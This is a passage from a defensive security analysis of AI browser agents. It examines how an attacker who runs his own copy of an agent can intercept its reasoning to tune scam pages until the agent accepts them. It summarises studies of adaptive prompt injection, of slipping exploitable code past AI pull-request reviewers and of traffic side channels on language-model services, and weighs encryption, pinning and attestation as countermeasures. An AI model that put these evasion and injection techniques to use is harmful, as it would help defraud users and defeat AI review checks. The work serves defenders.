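A company that inspects its staff's traffic could, like any other device owner, read the agent's reasoning and see screenshots of whatever its employees had open. This traffic can include private data. When Vekaria and colleagues tested Merlin, it collected what users had typed into web forms, including health records from a university portal and a social security number entered on a tax authority's site. A company that stores its decrypted traffic creates a second copy of such data, and someone who broke into the archive could both spy on the staff and study the agent's refusals. The security team can also use the archive to see which pages the agent accepted.

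An outsider on the network, such as an internet provider, can see which servers a machine contacts, when, and how much data passes between them. The outsider can't read the data itself unless someone tricks the agent into putting it somewhere visible. Trail of Bits did this by getting an agent to look up a domain name that contained private data. Machines often send such look-ups unencrypted, so anyone on the network path could have read the data.

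A website's owner sees only what the agent does there, such as which pages it loads, what it types and when it leaves. The first difficulty is telling an agent from a person. *A Whole New World (2025)* lists signs that can give an agent away, including unnatural mouse movements, forms that fill in instantly and traces of a known browser extension. But Zenity Labs considers Comet's actions indistinguishable from human input, because they go through Chrome's debugging interface. Both may be right, since a single click can look human even if the speed of the whole session doesn't. Where the agent runs also matters. *FP-Agent (2026)* notes that some browsing agents run in the cloud and others on the user's machine, and a cloud agent's requests would reach the site from a data centre.

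A scammer who owns the site can tell whether the agent handed over a password and, if it didn't, roughly how far it got, but not why. In Guardio's experiment, the attacker also owned the device, which let him see the agent's reasons.

### Five assumptions that fail

The design makes sense under certain assumptions about who is on the other end of the connection. Each assumption has some merit, but none holds when the attacker uses the product himself.

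TLS is worth keeping because it stops strangers on the network from reading the traffic. It doesn't hide the traffic from the attacker here, who is at one end of the connection, or from extensions like the ones Koi found, which are also at one end. Assuming that encrypted traffic is secret is still the most natural mistake, because TLS has made it safe to bank over café Wi-Fi and most people have only heard of eavesdroppers on the network.

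Vendors also tend to treat the client as under their control. Perplexity has some grounds for this, since it writes and updates Comet's extensions itself, but it cannot control who reads them. Zenity Labs read the extensions' code closely enough to describe the individual functions that enforce the agent's fixed rules. Guardio traces this exposure to the agent's move onto the user's machine, since earlier agents mostly worked inside the vendor's own systems. A device owner still cannot read anything that stays on the vendor's backend.

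The model's reasoning is internal only if the vendor keeps it on the backend, which Perplexity did not do. Because the reasoning reads like private notes, it is easy to assume that whatever the panel leaves out stays inside the system. A developer can check another product by searching a recording of its traffic for phrases that never appeared on the screen.

An attacker can read the same explanations as a customer, because his account looks like any other. If a warning includes the reasons a shop seems fake, the attacker can use them to fix the shop. ICAI describes how worries about hijacked agents led Perplexity to show more reasoning in Comet's panel, and given those worries, it is understandable to believe that explanations reach only the users they help. The explanations do help customers, and a vendor that removes them gives up some of that benefit.

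The last assumption, that an attacker has to try out an attack on victims, used to be nearly true. Scammers sent many versions of a message to many people and kept what worked. Each failed attempt could alert someone, and reports of these attempts helped others block the scam. An attacker with a copy of the agent can test attacks in private. Such testing also reveals weaknesses that nobody would think of. When Trail of Bits audited Comet, one of the auditors' attacks worked only because the text contained accidental spelling mistakes. Once they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent.

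Every rehearsal passes through Perplexity's servers, so the attacker has to send the vendor each draft of the page. Guardio describes this as training scams "offline", but it is offline only in the sense that no victim is involved.

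## Estimating what the feedback is worth to an attacker

Every draft of a tuned page passes through the vendor's servers, so the number of drafts the attacker needs matters. If he sees only the verdict, meaning whether the agent went ahead or stopped, he learns only that something on the page is wrong. A reason also shows him what to change, so he needs fewer drafts.

### A search with and without reasons

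Suppose a fake page has ten features that the attacker can change, and three of them cause the agent to reject the page. The attacker knows that three features are at fault but not which three. Each new version changes exactly three features of the original page, and the agent accepts it only if they are the right three.

With verdicts alone, the attacker has to guess the combination. There are (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 ways to choose three features from ten. If he tries them in random order, the right one is equally likely to come on any try from the first to the 120th, so he needs (1 + 120) / 2 = 60.5 tries on average.

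Now suppose that each refusal identifies one fault and the attacker corrects it before trying again. The first three submissions, starting with the original page, fail and each reveals a different fault. The fourth passes, so he has written three new versions instead of an average of 60.5.

The gap is so large because a bare refusal eliminates only one of the 120 combinations. The name of one fault eliminates 84, since there are only 36 ways to choose the other two from the remaining nine features. A second name leaves eight combinations, and a third leaves one.

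Feedback therefore gives a defender fewer attempts to notice. An account that sends its agent to sixty slightly different copies of one login page looks odd, but four visits could come from a customer having trouble with a website. Limits on attempts become less effective for the same reason. If the vendor cut the attacker off after ten new versions, he would succeed 8.3% of the time with verdicts alone (10 / 120) and every time with reasons. Only a limit of two new versions would stop him, which would also catch ordinary customers.

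The example simplifies a good deal:

- The rule about changing exactly three features is artificial. Without it, the attacker could change all ten and pass at once. It stands in for the fact that changes can cost him something, since a scam page without a login form collects no passwords.
- Every reason in the example is true, specific and possible to act on. Real objections can be vague or mistaken, and correcting one fault can introduce another.
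- A real attacker without reasons does not guess blindly. He knows roughly what makes a page look fake, and he can ask a language model of his own to criticise it. This makes 60.5 too high.
- The agent in the example always gives the same answer to the same page. Suppose instead that it accepted the right version only half the time. The attacker with verdicts alone could no longer discard a combination after one refusal, and his average would rise to 180.5 tries. With reasons, he would send the finished page twice on average instead of once.

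Guardio's page also passed in its fourth version, but the ten features and three faults are arbitrary, so the match means nothing.

### When a verdict is enough

An attacker's search can sometimes succeed even if the vendor withholds its reasons. In the best-known precedent, which comes from cryptography, yes-or-no answers were enough to decrypt data.

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes an attack on a common way of encrypting messages in blocks of a fixed length. The sender fills up the last block with extra bytes, called padding, in a set format. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the format, and usually sends back an error message if the padding is wrong.

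CBC, or cipher block chaining, is the rule that links the blocks. To recover a block of text, the receiver decrypts it and combines the result with the encrypted block before it:

text = decrypt(this block) ⊕ previous encrypted block

The operation ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Changing a byte in the previous encrypted block therefore changes the matching byte of the decrypted text in a predictable way. An attacker who has captured a message but doesn't have the key can send the server altered copies and see which ones produce a padding error. A byte has 256 possible values, so he needs at most about 256 copies before the padding is valid. He can then calculate the original byte and move on to the next one.

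An attacker who guesses one byte at a time needs at most about 16 × 256 = 4,096 messages to recover a 16-byte block. Guessing all 16 bytes together could take 256¹⁶ tries, a 39-digit number. In the byte-by-byte attack, cryptographers call the server a padding oracle because it answers the same yes-or-no question as often as the attacker asks.

In the web page example, each verdict covers three changes at once, so the number of possibilities is the product of the options for each change. The padding oracle gives a verdict on one byte at a time, so the total number of tries is only the sum of the tries for each byte. An AI browser's verdicts may fall somewhere between the two. If the agent stops at the first screenshot on one visit but requests the page's outline on the next, the attacker learns that his latest change got the page past the screenshot stage. He can work on one stage at a time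 without reading the agent's reasons.

The comparison with padding-oracle attacks can't be used to estimate numbers for AI browsers, because a padding check returns the same result every time and the arithmetic behind it is exact, while a language model may treat the same page differently on two visits.

Hiding the error message did not fully fix the problem either, because a server's response time could also reveal whether the padding was valid. According to the security notes of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, its versions since February 2003 carry out the same integrity check even when the padding is wrong, which makes response times nearly uniform. In 2013, two researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, announced Lucky Thirteen, an attack that used the small remaining differences.

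### Verdicts and explanations in code review

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of reasons and verdicts as feedback comes from software development, where a reviewer checks a proposed change, called a pull request, before the project accepts it. In October 2026, Gong, Zhang and colleagues had an AI attacker submit vulnerable code to an AI reviewer (*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*).

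The researchers collected 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 projects, each with a working exploit, a test that triggers the flaw. The attacker put the old flaw back into the code, submitted the result as a pull request and revised it after each rejection, for up to five rounds. An attack succeeded only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit still worked on the approved version. The second condition excludes cases in which the reviewer's explanation led the attacker to repair the flaw.

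They ran all 159 cases three times and varied only how much of the review reached the attacker.

| What the attacker received | Successful attacks out of 159 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 19 | 11.9% |
| The verdict and the location of the problem | 25 | 15.7% |
| The verdict, the location and an explanation | 33 | 20.8% |

In all three runs, the attacker and the reviewer both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 5. Gong and colleagues also tested a reviewer running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only with full feedback. The attacker succeeded 25 times in that test, which happens to match the location figure in the table.

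Giving the attacker the full explanation instead of only the verdict gained 14 successes and lost none. If the extra information had made no difference, each of those 14 cases would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 14 going the same way would be 1 in 8,192. This result remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the results for the two smaller steps do not. Adding the location to the verdict gained eight successes and lost two, and then adding the explanation gained ten and lost two. The experiment shows that the location and explanation together help an attacker, but not how much each contributes.

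The attacker who received only verdicts also had five rounds, so extra tries don't explain the gain, but extra effort might explain part of it. The researchers recorded about 826 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for the run with full feedback and 113 million for the run with verdicts. Some of this gap may come from how they recorded tokens. If it doesn't, the attacker worked much harder on the cases with explanations.

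Attacks succeeded about 74% more often when the project explained its verdicts, but more than half of the successes did not need an explanation. A project that sent only verdicts would still have approved 19 pieces of exploitable code.

The timing supports the point that defenders have few attempts to notice. With full feedback, 10 of the 33 attacks passed in the first round, before the reviewer had objected to anything. Another 12 passed in the second round, after a single explanation, and the remaining 11 took longer.

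Feedback also helped more when the attacker could change more in response to it. Against the same reviewer, an attack that used the objections only to rewrite the pull request's title and description succeeded 13 times, and one that could only rewrite a comment in the code succeeded twice. When the attacker could revise the code, edit the description and reply to the reviewer, the count rose from 33 to 70. The author of a fake shop controls nearly everything the agent sees there, so he may be more like this last attacker.

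Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to withhold locations and explanations once a security-sensitive problem appears. This also deprives honest programmers of help with fixing their code. The researchers cite an earlier test on 100 correctly rejected patches, in which a coding agent repaired 21% when given explanations and 8% without them.

A vendor may also be able to protect its system by improving the reviewer's judgement, even if the reviewer keeps explaining its decisions. The researchers repeated the 33 successful attacks against a reviewer instructed to check whether each revision removed the underlying flaw. This reviewer still gave full feedback, and it stopped 23 of the attacks. That number probably overstates the effect of the instructions, because some attacks that succeeded once would have failed on a second run anyway.

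### What attackers learn from visible behaviour

A separate group of studies looks at prompt injection. Here the comparison is between some feedback and none.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) mainly presents a way to train agents to resist such attacks, but it also reports a test, covering 1,187 cases, of what its attacking model gained from feedback. The target was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, before any of that training. It carried out simulated tasks such as shopping and banking, and the attacker could insert text into what the agent's tools returned up to three times per task.

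When the attacker had full feedback, which showed its own earlier attempts and what the agent had visibly done since, it succeeded in 38.75% of cases. Without feedback it succeeded in 29.57%. The difference of 109 successes is modest but real. The feedback never included the agent's private reasoning, so the gain came from visible behaviour.

Other versions of the test suggest that only part of the 9 points came from learning how the agent had reacted. An attacker who saw everything except the agent's latest behaviour succeeded in 36.82% of cases. One who received the history of a different task succeeded in 35.97%, less than 3 points below the full result. The attacker without feedback also lacked the record of the task in progress, so part of the gap probably came from knowing less about what the agent was trying to do.

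The researchers ran each version only once, so small differences between the versions mean little. When they repeated the full version with the same settings for another purpose, its success rate was 39.26%.

Extra tries seem to have helped an attacker little without feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the task's record succeeded in 28.56% of cases with a single insertion. Three insertions without feedback raised that rate by about one percentage point.

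In principle, more feedback can never hurt an attacker, because he can always ignore it. Zhang and colleagues state this formally:

best possible success rate with feedback ≥ best possible success rate without it

The rule holds for the best possible attacker under each condition. A real attacker may follow a misleading clue or waste a round on an objection that didn't matter. This may be why the attacker in the code review experiment lost two cases after learning the location of the problem, although chance could also explain it.

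In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (May 2026) took a similar approach, using an automated attacker that revised its injections based on the agent's visible replies and tool calls. Fixed rules labelled each result as success, partial success, detected or ignored. A language model then used the label, a description of what had happened and the earlier attempts to write a new injection. The attacker had no access to the internal calculations of the agent's model.

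In 510 simulated attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fixed prompts succeeded 32.9% of the time, and revising the prompts raised that to 47.8%. On three other models, revision raised the success rate by about 6 to 10 percentage points. In a test on Claude Code, which ran a model from the company MiniMax with all of the agent's actions approved automatically, the full method achieved five of nine malicious goals, while fixed prompts achieved one.

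These results show what a persistent attacker can do by observing an agent from outside, but they don't isolate the value of the feedback, because some of the gain must come from making more attempts. The fixed prompts were tried once on each case. The revising attacker could try up to seven versions of each of ten disguises on DeepSeek, and up to ten versions of each of 39 starting templates on Claude Code.

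A comparison with AgentVigil, an older automated method, narrows this down a little. AgentVigil also makes repeated attempts, but without a detailed diagnosis of why each one failed. It reached 39.2% on DeepSeek, 8.6 points below the newer method, but did slightly better on GLM-5.1, with 18.2% against 17.5%. The two methods also start from different material and search differently, so the diagnosis is only one possible cause of the gap on DeepSeek.

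The benefit also varied with the task. In a test on another model, Chen and colleagues added a full record of the attacker's earlier attempts to the rest of the method. This raised the success rate for single harmful actions only slightly, from 66.7% to 69.2%. For data theft, where the agent had to find private information and then send it, the rate rose from 34.4% to 60.2%. The record may help more with tasks that take several steps because it shows the attacker which steps already work. Tricking an agent into logging in to a fake shop also takes several steps, but nobody has tested whether the same pattern holds there.

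Feedback is worth much less against an agent with few weaknesses to find. One defence that Chen and colleagues tried on DeepSeek, restricting which tools the agent can use, held all three attack methods to a 0.4% success rate. Zhang and colleagues' training reduced their attacker's success rate to 0.17%, even when the attacker had feedback and three insertions. But a very low success rate for one adaptive attacker doesn't guarantee the same for another. GPT-5.4 succeeded against the trained agent in 14% of cases on another benchmark, where it could revise a failed attack once.

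### What intercepted traffic adds

Attackers were already using exposed reasoning before the Comet experiment. *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) revised its requests using the reasoning that models revealed when they refused earlier ones. But the main measurements of feedback cover what a system shows openly, and an interception proxy gives an attacker more.

| Study | With less feedback | With more feedback | Same limit on tries? |
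|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Verdict only: 11.9% | Location and explanation: 20.8% | Yes, five rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | No feedback: 29.57% | Earlier attempts and visible behaviour: 38.75% | Yes, three insertions |
| Chen and colleagues, on DeepSeek | Fixed prompts: 32.9% | Visible behaviour, with a diagnosis: 47.8% | No |

None of these experiments used an AI browser's traffic or a phishing page. The reviewer in the code experiment wrote its explanations for the person submitting the code, so they correspond to a warning in Comet's side panel. The other two attackers watched what the agent said and did, which any Comet user can do without a proxy. The gains therefore show how much it helps an attacker to have any feedback at all, and they shouldn't be credited to interception.

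To estimate what interception adds, a defender should take as the baseline an attacker who already reads the warnings and watches the screen. Comparing refusal messages, as the FORK study does, can show how much the attacker learns from the visible wording. The value of the hidden reasoning is whatever the attacker gains from it beyond that baseline.

That gain could be small if the panel already gives the main objections, or large if the agent goes ahead despite unspoken doubts of the kind Wu and colleagues found. OpenAI lets the attacker it uses internally read its browser agent's reasoning, presumably because it expects this to help, but that design choice doesn't show how large the gain is.

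Besides feedback, intercepted traffic can show an attacker how a system formats its internal messages. For the attack on Claude Code, Chen and colleagues used message formats they had learned from intercepted traffic to write 12 of their 39 starting templates. Excluding the easiest goal, these templates succeeded in 8 of 96 attempts (8.3%), compared with 5 of 216 (2.3%) for the general templates. The numbers are small and the templates differed in other ways, but knowing the formats may help an attacker before he has seen any refusals. Removing every reason for refusal from the traffic would not necessarily remove this advantage.

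The value of the hidden reasoning also depends on how much the vendor shows openly. If the panel displays only a refusal while the traffic carries the full reasoning, intercepting the traffic gives the attacker the whole explanation for the refusal.

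## What encryption hides, and from whom

Better encryption of the traffic does little against Guardio's loop, because the attacker's own copy of the browser has to decrypt the messages, and he controls the machine it runs on. It can still protect users from other people. The table shows which observers each measure keeps from reading the messages.

| Measure | Attacker with his own copy | Malicious extension on a victim's machine | Company inspecting its staff's traffic | Outsider on the network | Vendor's own staff |
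|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | No | No | No | Yes, apart from size and timing | No |
| Certificate pinning | Usually not; a strict version delays him | No | Usually not; a strict version stops the proxy | Yes, even if he obtains a false certificate | No |
| Second layer of encryption | Delays him | Sometimes | Stops the proxy | Adds little to TLS | No |
| Client attestation | Delays him, perhaps for a long time | Not by itself | Not by itself | No | No |
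| Protected server hardware | No | No | No | No | Largely |

The table leaves out website owners because none of these measures changes what they see, which is the agent's behaviour on their own pages.

### TLS and certificates the owner installs

Chrome keeps two lists of authorities that can vouch for a server. One covers the public internet. The other holds certificates that the user or an administrator has installed, and an interception proxy works because the device owner adds the proxy's certificate to this second list. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, the browser then shows the connection as secure and assumes that the owner has agreed to the interception. (Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome, and Perplexity built Comet on it.)

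The assumption makes sense for a browser that serves its owner. Antivirus programs, company networks and school filters all inspect traffic this way.

### Certificate pinning

With ordinary TLS, any public certificate authority that a machine trusts can issue a certificate for any website. An attacker who breaks into one authority could issue a certificate for the vendor's address and impersonate the backend. Pinning guards against this by giving the client a short list of public keys and having it reject any server whose certificate chain contains none of them. The chain runs from the server's own certificate up to the authority behind it.

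Google (2023), announcing pinning for Chrome on Android, considers pinning still useful where one company runs both the client and the server and the connection carries special privileges, as with browsers and automatic updates. An AI browser and its backend fit that description. Outdated pins can lock users out of a service, possibly for good, so a careful vendor also pins a backup key and has the client ignore pins that have gone too long without an update. Chromium's built-in pin list expires after ten weeks (Stark, 2022, *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation*).

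Chrome skips the pin check when a certificate chain ends in a certificate that the user or administrator installed, so pinning doesn't stop an interception proxy that relies on one. Without this exception, pinning should block the proxy too, because its certificate depends on the owner's key and not on one of the vendor's. Chromium's developers acknowledge that both malware and company filters can use this exception, but they accept it because the proxy's operator must already control the machine.

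*Key pinning should clarify status of pin validation with private trust anchors*, a mailing-list discussion at the IETF, the internet standards body, explains the exemption. Anyone with enough privileges to install a trusted certificate can presumably also turn pinning off entirely. Skipping the check only for those certificates at least keeps the pins working against false certificates from public authorities.

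Firefox has made the same choice by default, according to a bug report filed with its maker, Mozilla. The person who filed it had installed a certificate to reach some private websites and objected that it could now override every other site's pins. Firefox also had a strict setting that enforced the pins regardless.

Comet may have no pins for its backend. Stark notes that Chromium leaves pinning off by default in browsers other than Chrome, although their makers can add their own lists of pins. Guardio's and Kaul's recordings don't show whether Comet has pins, because a proxy with an owner-installed certificate works either if there are no pins or if the browser exempts such certificates from the pin check.

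Perplexity could remove the exemption. An ordinary proxy would then fail, and the attacker would have to alter the browser itself. Chromium's developers say that no application can defend against someone who runs software as the device's user, because that person can change program files and settings and read any of the account's data. Altering a browser takes more skill than installing a proxy, but one capable person can do it and share the altered copy.

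Strict pinning would also stop independent researchers from checking what the browser sends. Kaul used a proxy to discover that Comet reported page addresses with the assistant switched off, and users would have had a harder time learning this if pinning had blocked the proxy. A vendor that adopts strict pinning as a defense against attackers may find that it mostly blocks critics. The vendor would also lose customers whose companies insist on inspecting their traffic.

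### A second layer inside the messages

A vendor can encrypt each message before TLS encrypts the connection, so that a proxy that removes the TLS still cannot read the message. This protects users in a company that stores decrypted traffic, because a thief who breaks into the archive cannot read the messages either. It also hides them from any outside firm that handles connections for the vendor.

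Encryption is hard to use to hide commands from the device owner, because the client needs the key to read them. The key, or whatever the client uses to compute it, must therefore be on the owner's machine. Changing the key every session doesn't help, since the client has to obtain each new key too. The owner can also read the text after the client has decrypted it, without finding the key. Chromium's developers make a similar point about saved passwords, which are available from the browser's memory and developer tools even when the screen masks them.

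Comet's side panel has a further weakness because it is a web page. A device owner who controls the connection can change the code the page loads, including any decryption code.

A client can encrypt its uploads with a public key whose private key never leaves the backend, so that even the device owner's proxy can't decrypt them. But these uploads are screenshots of the owner's own screen. The reasoning the owner wants is sent from the backend to the client, which must be able to decrypt it.

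The backend can hide text even from the device owner by encrypting it with a key that only the backend holds. The client stores the encrypted text and returns it later without being able to read it. This only works for data that the client never needs to read, so it amounts to keeping the reasoning on the server. It can't hide commands, because the extension has to read them to carry them out.

How well a second layer of encryption works against a malicious extension depends on where the decryption happens. The extensions Koi found captured answers as the page received them, so they would have collected encrypted text if later code had decrypted the answers. Their makers could respond by copying the displayed text from the page. Comet's commands are probably safer, since they go to one of Comet's own extensions.

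### Attestation of the client

Attestation lets the backend check the client software connecting to it. A security chip in the user's machine records which software has started and signs the record with a key it is designed never to release. The backend compares the record with a list of approved versions and rejects altered clients.

This is probably the client-side measure that is hardest for the attacker to defeat. The key is still on his machine, but getting it may require attacking hardware instead of editing a file. He could also look for a flaw in an approved version of the browser that lets him read its memory without changing what the chip records. He only has to succeed once, on one machine, because the page he is tuning is meant for other people's machines.

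Even if attestation worked perfectly, an attacker could still see everything an approved client shows its user. He could film the screen, read the warnings and watch what the agent does on his own website. The studies of visible behaviour suggest that this is already useful feedback.

The vendor would also have to turn away some honest customers, such as people with older computers or modified operating systems. It might accept that for an agent with access to bank accounts, but it seems excessive for protecting the wording of a refusal, which the vendor could simply shorten.

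### Servers closed to their own operator

Some processors can encrypt a program's memory while it runs, so the server's administrators can't read it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the running program, and the client can check that statement before it uploads anything. This is the reverse of client attestation, because the user's device checks the server. It protects screenshots and private messages from curious employees, the company that rents out the servers, and anyone who steals an administrator's password. The user still has to trust the processor's maker and the program itself.

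Encryption does not stop an attacker who has his own copy of the browser. The protected program treats him as a customer and correctly sends him the agent's answers.

Hardware that stops the vendor from reading what its customers' agents see could even make an attacker harder to catch, because the vendor could no longer notice his repeated drafts as they pass through its servers. To keep that ability, the vendor would have to build the detection into the protected program and let only the alarms out. A vendor considering such hardware for its users' privacy should plan for this at the start.

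### What packet sizes give away

Encryption hides what a message says but usually not how long it is. For the ciphers that modern TLS connections commonly use, the relation is simple:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Language models produce their answers one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Suppose a service sends each word in its own packet, with any punctuation and the space that follows, and an answer begins "Sure, there is a". Counting the comma and spaces, the four pieces are 6, 6, 3 and 2 characters long. If the rest of each packet is always 100 bytes, an eavesdropper sees packets of 106, 106, 103 and 102 bytes and subtracts 100 from each to get those lengths.

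These four numbers don't identify the sentence, because "Well, there is a" produces the same ones. They do rule out "Sure, here is a", which gives 6, 5, 3, 2. Over a long answer the pattern becomes more distinctive, and a language model can suggest sentences that fit it.

Real traffic is only slightly more complicated. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's service for developers attached about 264 bytes of fixed data to each token and often put several tokens into one packet. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens, with a total of 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters.

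### Guessing the topic

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to detect conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of the question and sent each one up to 100 times to each of 28 models from several providers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic, holding back 20 of the 100 wordings for testing.

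The score rises as a classifier finds more of the target conversations and raises fewer false alarms, with 100% as a perfect result. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text puts these 17 above 98%, but its table supports that for only 12.) Packet sizes were usually enough without the timing. Scores were lowest for Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%.

A high score in a balanced test can mean little in practice, because an internet provider watches a great many conversations and very few of them concern money laundering. Suppose that one conversation in 10,001 is about the topic, the classifier detects 10% of such conversations, and it raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 of the others. Then on average:

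- correct alarms: 1 × 0.10 = 0.1
- false alarms: 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1

Half of all alarms are false, even though the false-alarm rate seems negligible. At a rate of one in 10,000, ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

McDonald and Bar Or address this by projecting their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They report that for 17 models, the classifier would catch between 5% and 20% of the conversations on the topic, and every alarm would be correct. This is their most worrying finding but also their weakest, because they never tested at that ratio. To measure a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, they would have needed several hundred thousand unrelated conversations per model.

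The published figures suggest that each test used only about 2,340 non-target conversations, a fifth of the total. For four models, the projected share of alarms that are correct drops from 100% to 10.5% as the classifier goes from catching 20% of the targets to catching half. A single false alarm in the test would produce that figure, because scaling from 2,340 conversations to 10,000 turns it into about 4.3 false alarms for every 0.5 correct ones. The 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a small sample. The researchers advise a conservative reading, but they also expect real attackers to do better with more data, and their classifiers did improve when they collected more data from one model.

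### Padding, batching and injected packets

A service can blur the pattern in three common ways. It can pad each message with a random amount of filler, batch several tokens and send them together, or inject dummy packets at random moments. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on GPT-4o mini.

| Countermeasure | Classifier's score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
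| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

None of these looks impressive, but the researchers chose GPT-4o mini for this summary because the countermeasures worked poorly on it. On most other models they tried, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk. The researchers also think random padding probably keeps the attack from being a practical threat for now, because a small loss of accuracy matters a lot when targets are rare.

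Padding hides packet sizes but not their timing. Injecting packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Batching makes the answer arrive in lumps, and its protection was uneven in services that already used it. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and still leaked the topic almost perfectly.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while other providers declined or never answered. All the results predate these fixes, so the scores describe the services as they were in the first half of 2025.

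Zhang and colleagues' NetEcho study examined which defences seven kinds of service actually used. Only the chat websites that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves had thorough protection, batching the text and padding it into packets of several thousand bytes. The same companies' services for developers mostly just put about two tokens in each packet. The study does not mention the padding that McDonald and Bar Or say OpenAI added to streamed responses in August, possibly because its data are older.

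The most important result for AI browsers is that when one company builds an app on another company's model, even careful padding by the model's provider ends at the app's server. If that server passes the words on to the user one by one, the eavesdropper sees the full pattern again. An AI browser whose vendor rents its model from another company has the same problem, so the vendor has to add padding on its own connection to the user.

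### From topics to text and activities

The NetEcho attack tries to recover whole conversations. The attacker first uses the same service to record thousands of his own conversations and their packet patterns. He then finds the recorded conversations whose patterns best match the victim's, and has language models write text that resembles those conversations and fits the observed lengths. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack recovers about 70% of the information in a conversation on average and succeeds 95% of the time.

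Both figures make the attack look more effective than it was. A reconstruction had to be only 50% similar to the original to count as a success, and the test conversations were medical and legal questions in standard formats, so any two of them had a lot in common. For the medical questions, the examples the attacker had looked up averaged 0.69 across the study's six similarity scores before he reconstructed anything. After the full attack, the average was between 0.69 and 0.86, depending on the service. The legal questions were less alike, and reconstruction raised their scores more. An eavesdropper can clearly learn more than the topic of a conversation, but the evidence doesn't show that he could read an ordinary, unpredictable one.

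An agent's traffic reveals more than a chatbot's because an agent works in steps, and each kind of step has its own traffic pattern. Generating an image, for example, produces some text, a pause and then a large burst of data. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that counts packets and bytes in short slices of time. It told five kinds of agent behaviour apart with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect).

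AgentPrint then predicted each person's line of work from the mix of agents they used. Its top three predictions, out of twelve occupational groups, included the right one for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations that use AI heavily and 69.1% of 49 real people, compared with 25% for random guessing. The agents in the study were specialised assistants for jobs such as literature searches and diagrams. The study leaves open how well the method would work on agents that operate a screen, as an AI browser's agent does. It would probably work to some extent, because such an agent alternates between uploading large screenshots and downloading small click commands, in a pattern that depends on the task.

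A benchmark from September 2026 covers both chatbots and teams of agents. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, put 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, which makes 60,000 interactions. From the encrypted traffic alone, their classifier named the right model 95.7% of the time. When it already knew the model, it put the prompt in the right one of six categories, such as coding or summarising, 67.4% of the time, where guessing would give 16.7%. It also examined teams of agents working together and recognised their task, out of ten kinds, in 85% to 86% of cases. (The abstract gives somewhat higher figures for all three.)

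The researchers ran small open models on their own server, without the padding that the big providers have added, so the numbers don't show how exposed a commercial service is today. The benchmark is more useful for judging defences. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all packet-size information from the data on agent teams, the classifier still recognised the task from timing in 54% to 59% of cases. Padding alone would therefore leave a good part of an agent's activity visible. Rewording the prompts lowered the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%, and varying the randomness of the answers lowered it to between 75% and 89%.

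### Could size and timing help to tune a page?

All of this research concerns an eavesdropper who wants to know what someone else is doing. None of the four studies uses packet sizes or timing to improve a deceptive page, and neither does any of the earlier work that Pouryousef and colleagues review. An attacker has little reason to try this against a browser that sends its reasoning to the client, because he can read the browser's objections to his page in plain words on his own machine.

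That could change if the vendor stopped sending the reasoning, but the device owner would still see whether the backend asked for the page's outline and how long it took to refuse. A long delay might suggest that the page nearly passed. If the backend sent the reasoning encrypted so that the client couldn't read it, the owner could still roughly estimate its length from the size of the encrypted text.

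The value of such hints to an attacker is unknown. Tiny timing differences were enough in the padding-oracle attacks, but a language model's response time also varies with server load and the randomness in its answers. The attacker would therefore have to repeat each visit several times to see a difference, which gives the vendor more chances to notice. A vendor can easily obscure the hints by delaying every refusal until the same minimum time has passed and padding any sealed text to a fixed length. The request for the outline is harder to disguise because the client has to answer it.

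## Sending less and explaining less

Encryption doesn't hide the vendor's messages from an attacker who owns the device, because he can read whatever his browser decrypts. The vendor can give him less feedback by sending only what each task needs. Many of these cuts don't make the browser worse for honest users. Refusal messages are harder to cut, because the reasons that help an attacker fix his page also help a customer understand why the agent stopped.

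### Going through the fields one by one

The recording of a test account gives a list of the fields that travel in each direction. For each one, the vendor asks whether the other end needs it for the task, and then takes the first of these steps that works:

1. Remove the field. To find out whether anything depends on it, switch it off and repeat a fixed set of ordinary tasks.
2. Coarsen it. The other end may need only the name of a site and not the full address, or a category and not a paragraph.
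3. Process it where it already is and send only the result.
4. Send it, but put any stored copy behind a login and delete it on a fixed date.

The last step is the weakest, since someone who copies a file on the first day still has it after the deadline. Applied to the five kinds of data in Comet's traffic, the procedure gives roughly this:

| Field | Does the other end need it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
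| Reasoning text | No | Keep it on the server and send a short status line instead |
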